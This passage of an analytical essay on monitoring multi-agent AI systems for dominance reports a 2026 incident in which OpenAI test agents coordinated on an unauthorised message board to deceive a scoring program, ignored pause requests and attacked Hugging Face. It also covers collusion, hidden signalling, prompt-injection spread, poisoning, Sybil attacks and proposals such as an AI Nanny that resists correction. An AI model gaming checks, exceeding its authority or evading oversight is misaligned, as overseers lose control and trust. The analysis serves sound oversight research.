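The closest thing to a monitor in Schneider's article is a "world-state sensor program", an integrated group of sensors that would track pandemic risks, biological weapons, environmental hazards and threats to computer networks. She thinks a global brain might use it to warn people of natural disasters and to inform climate research. However, the sensors wouldn't monitor the AI systems that interpret their readings, so they wouldn't reveal whether one of those systems was gaining control of the others.

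Schneider calls the global brain a dual-use technology because its abilities could also serve a surveillance state. A government that can combine readings from every camera and phone to find the start of an epidemic can also use them to find dissidents. It may not have to punish many people, since those who know they are being watched tend to behave accordingly. An authoritarian government would want to keep its global brain under control, but Schneider warns that it might fail. She also raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could act on false conclusions from such a sensor system and cause a disaster. The risk of surveillance applies to any monitoring system that collects enough data to be useful, even if its operators have better intentions.

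In her article, Schneider identifies these problems but doesn't propose a monitoring layer to solve them. She calls for further study and says that much will depend on regulation and international relations. In the title of their 2023 article, she and Kilian call for "guardrails and global cooperation", which could include a global monitor but could equally mean ordinary laws and treaties.

Schneider was a little more specific in a later interview with Eric Markowitz for the online magazine Big Think. She described AI systems that influence and train one another, and said that a megasystem is harder to monitor than a single model because there is no one culprit to point to. She suggested international dialogue, criticism from scholars and journalists whom the AI companies don't employ, and research into how whole networks of models work. The research she had in mind would apply something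 like circuit tracing, which Anthropic has used to examine how a language model represents concepts internally, to many models at once. She said she wasn't sure whether the means to build guardrails existed.

None of these suggestions is a global monitor. Independent critics can observe and judge, but they can't make anyone change a product. Circuit tracing across a network would address the lack of capacity, and it seems technically the most promising of her ideas. But researchers would need access to the inner workings of rival companies' models, and nobody has the authority to demand it, so the political half of the problem would remain.

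### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents coordinated in a way their developer, OpenAI, had not planned. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

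The main board began on 8 July, when an agent that was stuck on its task asked for help. Some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with such tasks had a common interest in finding a way to cheat. More than 50 agents joined the board within hours. Over the next few days they set up joint projects to deceive the program that scored the test, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the attack grew out of these projects and that its main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort was pointless because the scoring program didn't contain the check the agents were trying to get around.

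One agent also acted somewhat like a leader. It handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work to others. But during its active periods, this coordinator issued only about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The group also did not behave like a single mind. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few that refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

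The incident supports Schneider's view that groups of AI agents can organise themselves in harmful ways that nobody planned. Inspecting one agent would not have revealed the division of labour. But the agents' coordination may have come partly from their training. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in groups, and it believes they carried this habit over into settings where it had not permitted communication.

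The size of the group is better established than its motives. The investigators had a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the outside review to the events of 7 to 13 July. The company could also remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

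OpenAI owned the agents and had access to everything, but it still failed to see the group in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

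OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI, which already knew the details of the attack when it made the claim. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, says the outside investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

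The investigators also faced a small version of the network identification problem. Agents used message boards other than the main one, including one that predated it by about five hours. The investigators had the owner's help in finding the limits of a group that had existed for less than a week, but their data still missed a small part of the communication.

However, all of the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the incident does not show the kind of hybrid megasystem that worries Schneider most. Two of the company's models took part, and Greenblatt estimates that one accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Most of the agents therefore ran on the same model, and many had the same reason to cheat. Agents from rival companies would have different models and conflicting instructions, which might make them less likely to cooperate. But an agent that accepts a stranger's go-ahead as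 permission might accept one from a competitor's agent just as readily.

Common ownership also made the response much simpler. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests, isolate the model mainly responsible and give the investigators its records. If three companies had each owned 400 of the agents, each could have stopped only its own, and the investigators would have needed an invitation from all three.

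## What it means for one component to dominate

The agent that coordinated parts of the Hugging Face attack influenced the group but did not control it. A monitor meant to prevent a takeover needs a definition of dominance that separates influence from control.

A component dominates when it has a lasting ability to decide outcomes for the whole system against the wishes of the others. A battery owner with the only spare power on one cold evening has a strong position, but only briefly. A company that runs its own power plants as it pleases is not deciding outcomes for the whole system. A company whose proposals always pass because everyone likes them may never have had to overcome opposition. A component can also dominate without giving orders, because the others may stop proposing things it would oppose.

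To apply the definition, suppose B and C both work toward an outcome that A works against, and they have a year to find a way around A. If A would still prevent that outcome, A dominates the grid. Nobody can normally run this experiment, so a monitor has to estimate the result from ownership, contracts and technical dependence.

### Look-alikes and hard cases

Size is an unreliable warning sign of dominance, though it is the most obvious one. Company A might supply 60 per cent of the grid's power and still be unable to set the price if B and C have enough idle plants to replace whatever A withholds.

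Dominance can be harder to judge in a very small component. Suppose a firm with ten employees and no power stations runs the only weather feed all three companies trust. If it reports that the wind is dying, all three agents hold back their batteries. The companies could catch a false report of calm when their turbines kept spinning all afternoon, and every exposed lie would reduce the trust that the firm's influence depends on. But distortions within the normal error of the instruments would be hard to detect and could still move a price. If rival weather stations would take two years to build, the firm could also threaten to switch off the feed. Under those conditions it dominates the market despite its size, though it would not if a good second feed were available tomorrow.

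A component can be popular without being dominant if its users are free to leave. If A, B and C all buy forecasts from one service because it is the best, they will leave when a better one appears. Leaving is harder when everyone would like to go but nobody wants to go first. For example, an agent's reputation record may exist only on one trading platform, so an agent that moves alone would have no reputation elsewhere. The platform's dominance is then real but limited, because it can impose terms that all its users dislike only as long as moving would be worse for them.

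In collusion, several components hold power together, and any of them can end the arrangement. Reid and colleagues distinguish three forms. In explicit collusion, agents discuss their strategy openly. In tacit collusion, each agent learns from the others' prices that undercutting doesn't pay. In steganographic collusion, agents hide signals in their choice of words or in the size and timing of their bids. Suppose agent B matches agent A's price rises because A has enough spare capacity to flood the market and ruin B otherwise. The prices look the same as in tacit collusion, but A dominates because B can't leave. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor would need information about what A could do to B, as well as the prices.

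A cascading failure affects everyone, but nobody chooses or steers the result. The faulty weather station changed the whole market in this way. The distinction between failure and control is less clear in what Reid and colleagues call cascading infection, in which malicious instructions hidden in a message make each agent that reads them pass them on. If the attacker has no further contact with the infected agents, the infection spreads like an epidemic. If the instructions also tell each agent to check a web page for new orders, the attacker controls every infected agent for as long as the infection lasts. Attackers are already trying to plant such instructions. One assessment of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, found 506 attempts in 72 hours, though that figure does not show how many succeeded.

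Agents that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. This makes a grid fragile but doesn't give anyone control over it. The model's supplier, however, might have that control. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can change the behaviour of all three companies' agents overnight. If the companies run copies on their own machines, the supplier can't alter them later, but someone may have tampered with the model beforehand. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning a small fraction of the training examples planted hidden behaviour that survived further training.

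### Three measures

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to screen mergers, measures how concentrated a set of shares is:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of component $i$, and $n$ is the number of components. The index equals 1 when one component has everything and $1/n$ when all shares are equal. If companies A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the grid's generating capacity, then $H = 0.25 + 0.2401 + 0.0001 = 0.4902$. Two equal companies would score 0.5, so on this measure the grid is practically a duopoly.

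Now suppose that the companies vote on the market rules, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and that a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The Banzhaf index measures how often each member's vote is decisive. It takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1965, although Lionel Penrose had worked it out in 1946. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If $\eta_i$ is the number of winning coalitions to which member $i$ is critical, the member's share of power is

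$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \eta_j}$$

The grid has three winning coalitions:

| Coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

B and C have only 50 votes between them, so they can't win without A. A is critical three times, while B and C are critical once each, so A has 60 per cent of the power and B and C have 20 per cent each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because either one can only supply the votes that A lacks.

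Component A can't pass anything alone, so it does not fully dominate the vote. But it can block any change, and if the existing rules already favour it, this veto gives it almost as much power as a majority would.

If A acquires a single vote from B, the weights become 51, 48 and 1, and A can pass any motion alone. Its Banzhaf share rises from 60 to 100 per cent. If generating capacity shifts by the same amount, the Herfindahl index moves only from 0.4902 to 0.4906, so a monitor that tracked only shares of votes or capacity would barely register A taking control.

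The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which can be misleading. If C always votes with A because A is its biggest customer, A has 51 votes in practice. The exact percentages also depend on the method. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on the order in which members join a coalition, gives A about 67 per cent and the others about 17 per cent each. B is no stronger than C under either method, and that finding deserves more confidence than either set of percentages.

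Much of the influence in a collective system never passes through a vote. An interaction graph, a map of which components exchange messages, money or data, can show some of it. One common measure on such a graph is betweenness centrality, which counts how often a component lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$C(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

For each pair of other components $s$ and $t$ with a route between them, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$.

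In a simple map, the weather feed sends data to all three agents, and each agent exchanges offers and prices with the trading platform. The platform scores 6 because all six routes from one company's agent to another's run through it. Each agent scores one third because there are three equally short routes from the weather feed to the platform, one through each agent. The weather feed only sends data, so it never lies between two other components and scores 0.

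Betweenness is therefore good for finding intermediaries but useless for finding the small weather firm. Counting outgoing connections works better, because the feed and the platform each have three, while every agent has one. But that count doesn't show whether the agents could get their weather data elsewhere. To find out, a monitor would have to remove the feed from the map and check which agents could still do their jobs.

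### How an advantage could feed on itself

A single day's measurement can't show whether a component's power will last. Power is more likely to last if it reinforces itself, as in substrate capture, where some agents' influence over the shared infrastructure brings them still more influence. Reid and colleagues give reputation as one example. Agents with a good record attract more business, which produces more ratings and then more business, even if a newcomer's work is just as good.

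Reid and colleagues' main example is a loop in which a more capable agent gets better deals, earns more money, and buys computing power that makes it more capable still. They attribute the full loop to an extrapolation by Nenad Tomašev and co-authors, and cite a negotiation experiment as evidence for its first step.

In that experiment, described in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained over 50 real products drawn from vehicles, electronics and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The budgets given to buyers' agents ranged from a fifth above the retail price to a fifth below the wholesale cost. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. A language model estimated the wholesale costs and judged when the two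 sides had reached a deal.

Zhu and colleagues measured the financial effect of unequal ability by first having DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, negotiate with itself, then replacing one side with a weaker model. Weaker sellers took in 7 to 14 per cent less than in the even match, while weaker buyers paid only 1 to 2 per cent more. The comparison uses only the 39 cases that every pairing completed. The average price in these cases was about 1.4 million dollars, so the percentages probably reflect property sales more than anything else.

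Better bargaining did not always produce more profit. OpenAI's o3 was best at getting a good price, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit, about 13 times that of the much older GPT-3.5.

These results are decent evidence that a more capable agent can take money from a less capable one, at least in a simulation with models from 2025 or earlier. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the loop, because each negotiation was separate and no agent could invest its winnings. Zhu and colleagues did find that larger versions of one model family got better deals than smaller ones. Larger models need more computing power, so this is some evidence for the step from computing power back to capability.

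The loop can also break between wealth and capability. If B and C can rent the same model as A at the same price, A's extra profit buys no advantage in bargaining. The loop is more dangerous if A can buy something exclusive, such as the sensor network. Reid and colleagues suggest that taxes, ceilings or a reset of reputation scores might correct capture after it happens. They note that similar loops already exist in human economies, but acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing their shared infrastructure at scale. The mechanism is plausible and there is some evidence for one step, which is enough reason to watch for capture but not to assume that it is under way.

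### Many that act as one, and one that poses as many

The agents of several companies might together become a single component. Reid and colleagues call it emergent collective agency when a population of agents has capabilities or goals that no single member has. They cite an experiment by Christoph Riedl in which agents, when prompted to consider what the others might do, settled into stable, distinct roles that nobody had assigned. If the agents of A, B and C formed a lasting group like this, it could dominate all three owners, whereas the members of an ordinary cartel usually profit from it. The Hugging Face attackers are a real example of such self-organisation, but they all had the same owner.

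A simpler form of collective behaviour is a convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a group of 24. Even so, each group settled on a single letter, which took only about 15 rounds with three of the four models.

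The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. When the only choices were Q and M, agents without memory picked each about equally often, but the groups agreed on M more often than on Q. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the groups' preference.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and planted agents that always played the other one. Once there were enough of these committed agents, all the others switched. The share required ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent figure came from a population of 48, so a single committed agent was apparently enough. In an earlier laboratory experiment with human subjects, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

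The lowest figure is less alarming than it looks. A group gave up its letter more easily when it already leaned towards the alternative, and groups built on one model, Llama 3.1, abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents. The agents also had no stake in which letter the group adopted, since every match earned the same reward. So the experiment shows that a few committed agents can set an arbitrary convention, but not that they can get the others to act against their own interests. Even an arbitrary convention could matter on the grid, for instance if the agents used one weather feed by default and the companies built their systems around it.

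A single actor can form a committed minority through a Sybil attack, in which it poses as many actors by registering false identities or by taking over other agents and speaking through them. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that uses three of its identities to praise a fourth. A stranger who checks the fourth's reputation finds what looks like a widely used and reliable partner.

Moltbook's 1.5 million agents have roughly 17,000 identifiable owners, or nearly 90 agents per owner, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent interests behind them. This ratio has also been treated as some evidence of fabricated identities, but it is weak evidence of an attack because one person can openly run many agents.

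False identities also distort the measures of dominance. Suppose A disguises itself as fifty companies, each with 1 per cent of the capacity and one vote. The Herfindahl index falls from 0.4902 to 0.2452, as if concentration had halved. The error in the Banzhaf index is even larger. B appears to face 51 tiny rivals, so its calculated share of power rises from 20 per cent to almost 100, even though A's fifty accounts still vote together. A monitor that trusted the register would investigate B instead of A.

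### When dominance does harm

The grid operator itself nearly meets the definition of dominance, since its orders bind all three companies regardless of what they want. Few people would abolish this power, because the companies can't negotiate quickly enough to keep the grid in balance.

Systems without a coordinator also have problems. Reid and colleagues cite the GovSim simulations, in which language-model agents shared a limited resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents used it up quickly in most rounds, although they could have followed a sustainable strategy. Agents that shop for electricity could all rush to the cheapest seller, which might then raise its price and send them all to the next one.

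Most companies would rather have an operator that sometimes overrules them than no operator. B may object to a particular order and still support the rules that allow it. This makes the operator's power much easier to defend, as long as B can appeal bad orders and the companies can replace an operator that abuses its position.

It also matters whether the operator gains from its own decisions. If A ran the control room, its orders might be the same on most evenings. But when prices were high, A could disconnect one of B's plants and call it a safety measure, and B would struggle to prove otherwise. Dominance does the most harm when a component can profit at the others' expense and they can't appeal its decisions or replace it.

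A monitor should not treat dominance as misconduct, because A could earn a dominant position simply by building the best forecasting service, and punishing it for that could leave everyone worse off. But dominance still needs attention, because A's interests may change after B and C have dismissed their own forecasters and can no longer manage without the service.

Even a system that needs one coordinator needs it only for some decisions. A power grid changes fast enough to justify giving the operator final authority over which plant must cut its output in the next minute. But nobody has to decide within seconds whether a new company may join the market, so the operator's control of the market register needs a separate justification.

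## Proposals for a single global monitor

The example grid has an operator, but nobody does that job for the world's AI systems. Several writers have proposed a single body or machine to do it, ranging from an institute that collects facts to a superhuman machine that commands robots. Most of them worried about accidents, terrorists or a runaway superintelligence, and few were concerned with dominance by one component. Even a monitor that worked as intended might therefore miss Company A's purchase of the weather sensors.

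### An observatory that publishes facts

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments scientific information about the climate. The observatory's members would be governments, scientific bodies and universities, and they would nominate the contributors. Scientists would do most of the work, and governments would decide how to respond to the findings.

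The observatory would keep a worldwide database of AI incidents in a standard format. It would also keep a registry of the most consequential AI systems, chosen by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. Working groups would study the effects on jobs, education, media and health care, and an annual report would include forecasts for the next two or three years. In the original proposal, the observatory would also offer policy options and model laws. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, leaves these out. That makes the observatory's role clearer, because drafting laws goes beyond observing.

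The observatory could not compel anyone to give it information. Mulgan and colleagues acknowledge that much about AI is deliberately secret, and they suggest rewarding whistleblowers. They would also like the observatory to set rules for access to models, but its members would have to give it that authority. In the grid example, the database would include the afternoon shortage if someone reported it. Comparing the shortage with similar episodes elsewhere might then show that agents sharing a data feed tend to fail together. The observatory would probably miss A's purchase of the sensors, because the purchase isn't an incident and the registry would list AI systems rather than the owners of their data sources.

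The proposal sets no end date for the body, which has so little power that it hardly needs one. The main evidence for the proposal is the IPCC, which shows that rival governments can support a common scientific institution. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, whereas much of the important information about AI belongs to companies that profit from keeping it private. Mulgan and colleagues also concede that the United Nations has created many committees on digital technology, "generally with little effect".

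### AI systems that check other AI systems

In the opinion article *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, an AI researcher, called for "AI Guardians", AI systems that verify whether other AI systems obey the law and correct them if they don't. They doubted that people could do this checking alone. A system that keeps learning after release can drift away from its programmers' guidelines, and they thought no person could follow the changes in real time. Many systems are also opaque, sometimes because the owner wants secrecy and sometimes because even the programmers can't trace how the system reached a result.

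The guardians in the article have different jobs. An interrogator investigates after something has gone wrong, such as a series of drone crashes. An auditor reviews decisions like those of hospital software that helps choose treatments for intensive care patients. A monitor in a self-driving car checks that the car hasn't learned to speed by copying human drivers. An enforcer might warn a military contractor that keeps getting hacked. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer could alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance. The article also describes ethics bots, which infer their owner's moral preferences from past behaviour and guide the owner's machines accordingly.

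Together, the guardians would have all three powers, but no single guardian would watch everything. Manufacturers and owners would install some of them, and courts and police would use others. The article mentions no end date, but people would keep an off switch for both the guardians and the systems they check.

On the grid, a guardian alongside each company's agent could check the agent's offers against the market rules. During the episode with the faulty weather station, three such guardians would have approved three lawful decisions. Guardians that pooled their records might have detected the pattern, but the article doesn't propose this.

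Etzioni and Etzioni argue that a guardian can be less intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system can't outwit it. A household circuit breaker, for example, is much simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison works well for enforcing a speed limit but is less helpful for preventing dominance, because no single quantity passes a limit when one component gains control of the others. The plan to give people the final say is also in tension with the claim that people can't follow what AI systems do, since whoever holds the off switch would have to rely largely on the guardians' own reports.

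The evidence consists of cases in which somebody needed an investigator. In 2015, for example, university researchers found that Google was more likely to show ads for highly paid executive jobs to users its algorithm classified as men. Such cases show a demand for checking, but not that a guardian would do it well. The article is framed as a call for research.

### A supervisory layer with a kill switch

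*The Sentinel System* (2026), a January preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes one independent layer above every advanced AI system in the world. The layer would inspect behaviour, look for anomalies and keep cryptographically protected audit records. It would also certify that systems comply with laws such as the European AI Act, and it would have an external kill switch to stop them. The preprint presents Sentinel as infrastructure for "the age of intelligent machines", which suggests that it is not meant to be temporary.

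The January version contains no experimental results. A second preprint, released in May, also titled *The Sentinel System* (2026) and also not peer-reviewed, reports a first controlled experiment. The software assigns a risk level to each action an agent proposes, then allows, modifies or blocks the action. The experiment compared judging each action alone with judging whole sequences of actions. Checks on single actions classified them correctly but missed gradual escalation. A version that added up risk over time detected the escalation early enough to intervene.

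This finding matters for dominance because a component can gain control in small steps. Company A might ask the weather firm for a longer history of readings, then for access a few minutes before everyone else, and then for permission to correct faulty data. Each request sounds reasonable, but granting all three would give A control over what B and C can see.

The experiment provides some evidence that such a filter can work in a controlled setting. It provides little evidence for the global layer, whose greatest difficulties are institutional. Developers everywhere, including those in countries that distrust each other, would have to pass their agents' actions through it. The January preprint calls the layer neutral, but that doesn't settle who could appoint its staff or use the kill switch.

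A kill switch is also hardest to use on a component that everyone needs. If A supplies 60 per cent of the grid's power, stopping its agent at six in the evening could cause the blackout the monitor is meant to prevent, unless A's staff can run the plants by hand.

Some supporters of worldwide oversight reject a single layer. In *DPL*, a self-published chapter, Jon Kurishita calls centralised global control "impractical and undesirable". Kurishita would instead divide the world into "AI domains" that each enforce their policies locally, while a network of specialised agents deals with rogue AI outside those domains. But a Federation of Ethical Agents would govern that network, so the design is still partly centralised.

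### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, who later imagined an AGI at the centre of the global brain, had already proposed a far more powerful monitor. His magazine essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes building an AI that is only mildly superhuman and letting it keep the planet under control, so that humanity survives until people know how to bring about a good Singularity. The Singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows.

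The Nanny's intelligence would be mildly superhuman, about as far above people as people are above apes. It would be connected to powerful online and physical surveillance systems all over the world. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

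Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people will become less and less able to monitor all this themselves. He thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a Singularity. He considers a permanent restraint on technology undesirable, so the Nanny must hand over control of the world within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

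Under the 200-year limit, the Nanny would hand over control to a more intelligent AI, and none of its listed goals returns control to people. Because the Nanny would also block technologies that threaten it, it would strongly influence which successor anyone could build. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel's later journal article, also allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

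Goertzel more or less agrees with critics who told him that setting up the Nanny would require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders understand the risks. Once set up, the Nanny would largely run itself.

Goertzel responds to the objection that the Nanny might become a dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. A machine need not share human ambition, but a Nanny that faithfully pursued badly specified goals could do as much harm as an ambitious one. It would also resist correction, because it would have no reason to replace those goals with better ones. Goertzel calls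 this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He proposes giving the Nanny a further goal of staying open to thoughtful suggestions that it has misunderstood its instructions, though he grants that it might misunderstand that goal too.

The inhibition against unpopular actions also protects only majorities, so it could allow a policy that ruined one small country. It relies on the Nanny itself to predict what people would oppose.

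Goertzel argues that someone could build the Nanny, citing a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI in which a sizeable share of the experts thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades. The survey is evidence about the Nanny's feasibility, but not its safety. Goertzel advises getting to know such a system before giving it much power, and compares it to government, which he dislikes but thinks people need. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because people can vote out or overthrow a government, but the Nanny would be built so that they couldn't remove it.

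### Turchin's AI police

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated manuscript, Alexey Turchin argues that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back the problem of control that it was supposed to solve. He would provide the same protection with narrow AI, which outperforms people at particular tasks such as breaking codes or searching surveillance data but lacks general intelligence. The system's strength would come from the amount of data it could use.

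These tools would form an "AI Police" whose main job would be to stop anyone from creating a dangerous AI. It would identify every laboratory and researcher capable of forbidden work, place instruments in the laboratories and look for early signs of danger. Turchin compares this with the police in New Orleans, who used Palantir software to identify potential criminals by their social-network activity and then watched them more closely. He says the AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots.

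Someone would need enough power to install a global monitor everywhere. Turchin thinks the most likely candidate is the secret service of a nuclear superpower, probably the US National Security Agency or an agency of the Chinese government. Such an agency has money, sensors and data, and it can use published AI research without publishing its own. In his plan, the agency first gains a decisive advantage and confirms it. It then takes over the world, sets up the AI Police, and either bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path. He gives no date for ending the surveillance. He thinks the initial advantage might last no more than a year, so the agency would have to act quickly.

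Turchin says he is describing what a hypothetical rational agent would do rather than recommending it. He calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and he would much prefer a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, although he thinks it would need an AI Police too. But he concludes that the approach "could be our only chance" to prevent a hostile superintelligence, which comes fairly close to a recommendation.

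Turchin's best historical example is the Allied machine that helped break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The machine was narrow but gave the Allies a great advantage, and they could tell they were ahead because the Axis didn't switch to harder codes. But the Allies still had to fight for years to win, so the example is weak evidence that superior data analysis could produce an "almost peaceful" takeover. Turchin, whose latest references date from 2018, also assumed that narrow AI would advance while general AI lagged behind. Today's language models can do many kinds of work, so a police force of narrow tools would have to oversee systems more versatile than itself.

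He warns that an agency that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. One that succeeded could become a totalitarian government, or officials could use the system for private gain. He adds that highly centralised surveillance often fails to monitor its own centre. The agency would dominate every other component of the collective system from the moment of the takeover, before the AI Police began work. This would defeat the purpose for anyone who wants a monitor to prevent dominance.

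### A night watchman for the world

In the forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an alignment researcher proposed a guardian with a narrower role, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) modelled on the night-watchman state. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of this state, which protects people from violence and theft, stops others from building rival forces, and does little else.

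The post assumes that researchers have worked out how to align a superintelligence, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals they intend. The remaining danger comes from people. A small group might release an engineered virus, or a country losing the race to build superintelligence might start a nuclear war. The United States and China could prevent both by building the night watchman together as the centrepiece of a treaty. They would agree on its duties in writing and let each other inspect the training to make sure nobody had added a secret means of control.

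The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national police. It would observe the world closely enough to notice such threats, with as little intrusion as possible. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would block or audit the training of any superintelligence that might rival it, and keep improving itself so that it could let other AI systems become more capable without losing its lead.

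Beyond keeping the peace, the post's night watchman would stop countries from making premature claims to outer space and from using underhanded negotiating tactics. One commenter replied that no major power would accept a ban as vague as the one on negotiating tactics. Even keeping the peace requires difficult judgements. For example, another commenter asked what the night watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The post suggests that a court-like panel could settle such ambiguities, or that the superintelligence could simulate a panel and follow its likely decision.

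A consensus of the major powers could change the night watchman's duties or retire it, but it would resist attempts to shut it down by any other procedure. The post would leave the names of today's powers out of the rules, because the United States and China may not be important in a hundred years. That is a sensible precaution. However, requiring consensus also lets any one major power veto the night watchman's retirement indefinitely, and a country that benefited from its decisions could do so, much as A could block every change to the grid's rules with 50 of the 100 votes.

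One commenter in the discussion suggested that an AI could search homes and laboratories for biological weapons and then have its memory erased, apart from an official report on weapons. A human inspector who searched just as widely couldn't forget whatever else was there. Another commenter answered that people would have little reason to trust a promise to search only for weapons, and that a government might later be tempted to extend the searches. Erasing memories would reduce what a monitor knows about everyone, but outsiders would need some way to verify the erasure.

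The proposal relies on argument and historical analogy, and includes no experiment or detailed design. The main analogy is the US Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave trade and the representation of the states because they all wanted a union. This shows that rivals can agree on a common authority when they need one badly enough. But the compromise over slavery ended in civil war some seventy years later, so an agreement that everyone signs can still leave the most dangerous dispute unresolved.

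The night watchman would probably do nothing about A's purchase of the weather sensors, because A used no force and built no rival superintelligence. The watchman's role in the post does include preventing permanent lock-in, which might cover a company whose control had become irreversible, but by then B and C might have depended on A for years.

### What governments and companies have in late 2026

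None of these global monitors exists. The nearest official equivalent is the European Commission. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as large language models. It can demand documents from providers, test their models or appoint independent experts to do so, fine providers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission therefore has all three powers over every company that offers such a model in the European Union.

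The Commission also has a limited view across companies. The Act gives each provider duties for its own models. The Commission can compare several providers' files and the serious incident reports that makers of the most capable models must send, but these don't give it a continuous view of what agents from different companies do to one another after release. In the grid example, it could investigate the supplier of the model that all three agents use. A's purchase of the sensors would be a more natural case for a competition authority, which can examine a merger without knowing anything about AI.

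In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel lets one government tell the other about an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Each side can learn a little more about the other's systems, but only what the other chooses to share, and neither gains the power to judge or stop those systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could observe far more than an observatory that relies on reports, and they could judge what they found. They could also halt a system, but only if the company had agreed to let them, and the outside investigators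 of the Hugging Face incident did not have that power.

An embedded evaluator normally has access to only one company. An organisation with staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle look for dangerous interactions between the two companies' agents. It would need permission to combine records from both, and each company would have to accept that people who know its secrets also work inside its rival.

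## How a monitoring layer would detect dominance and intervene

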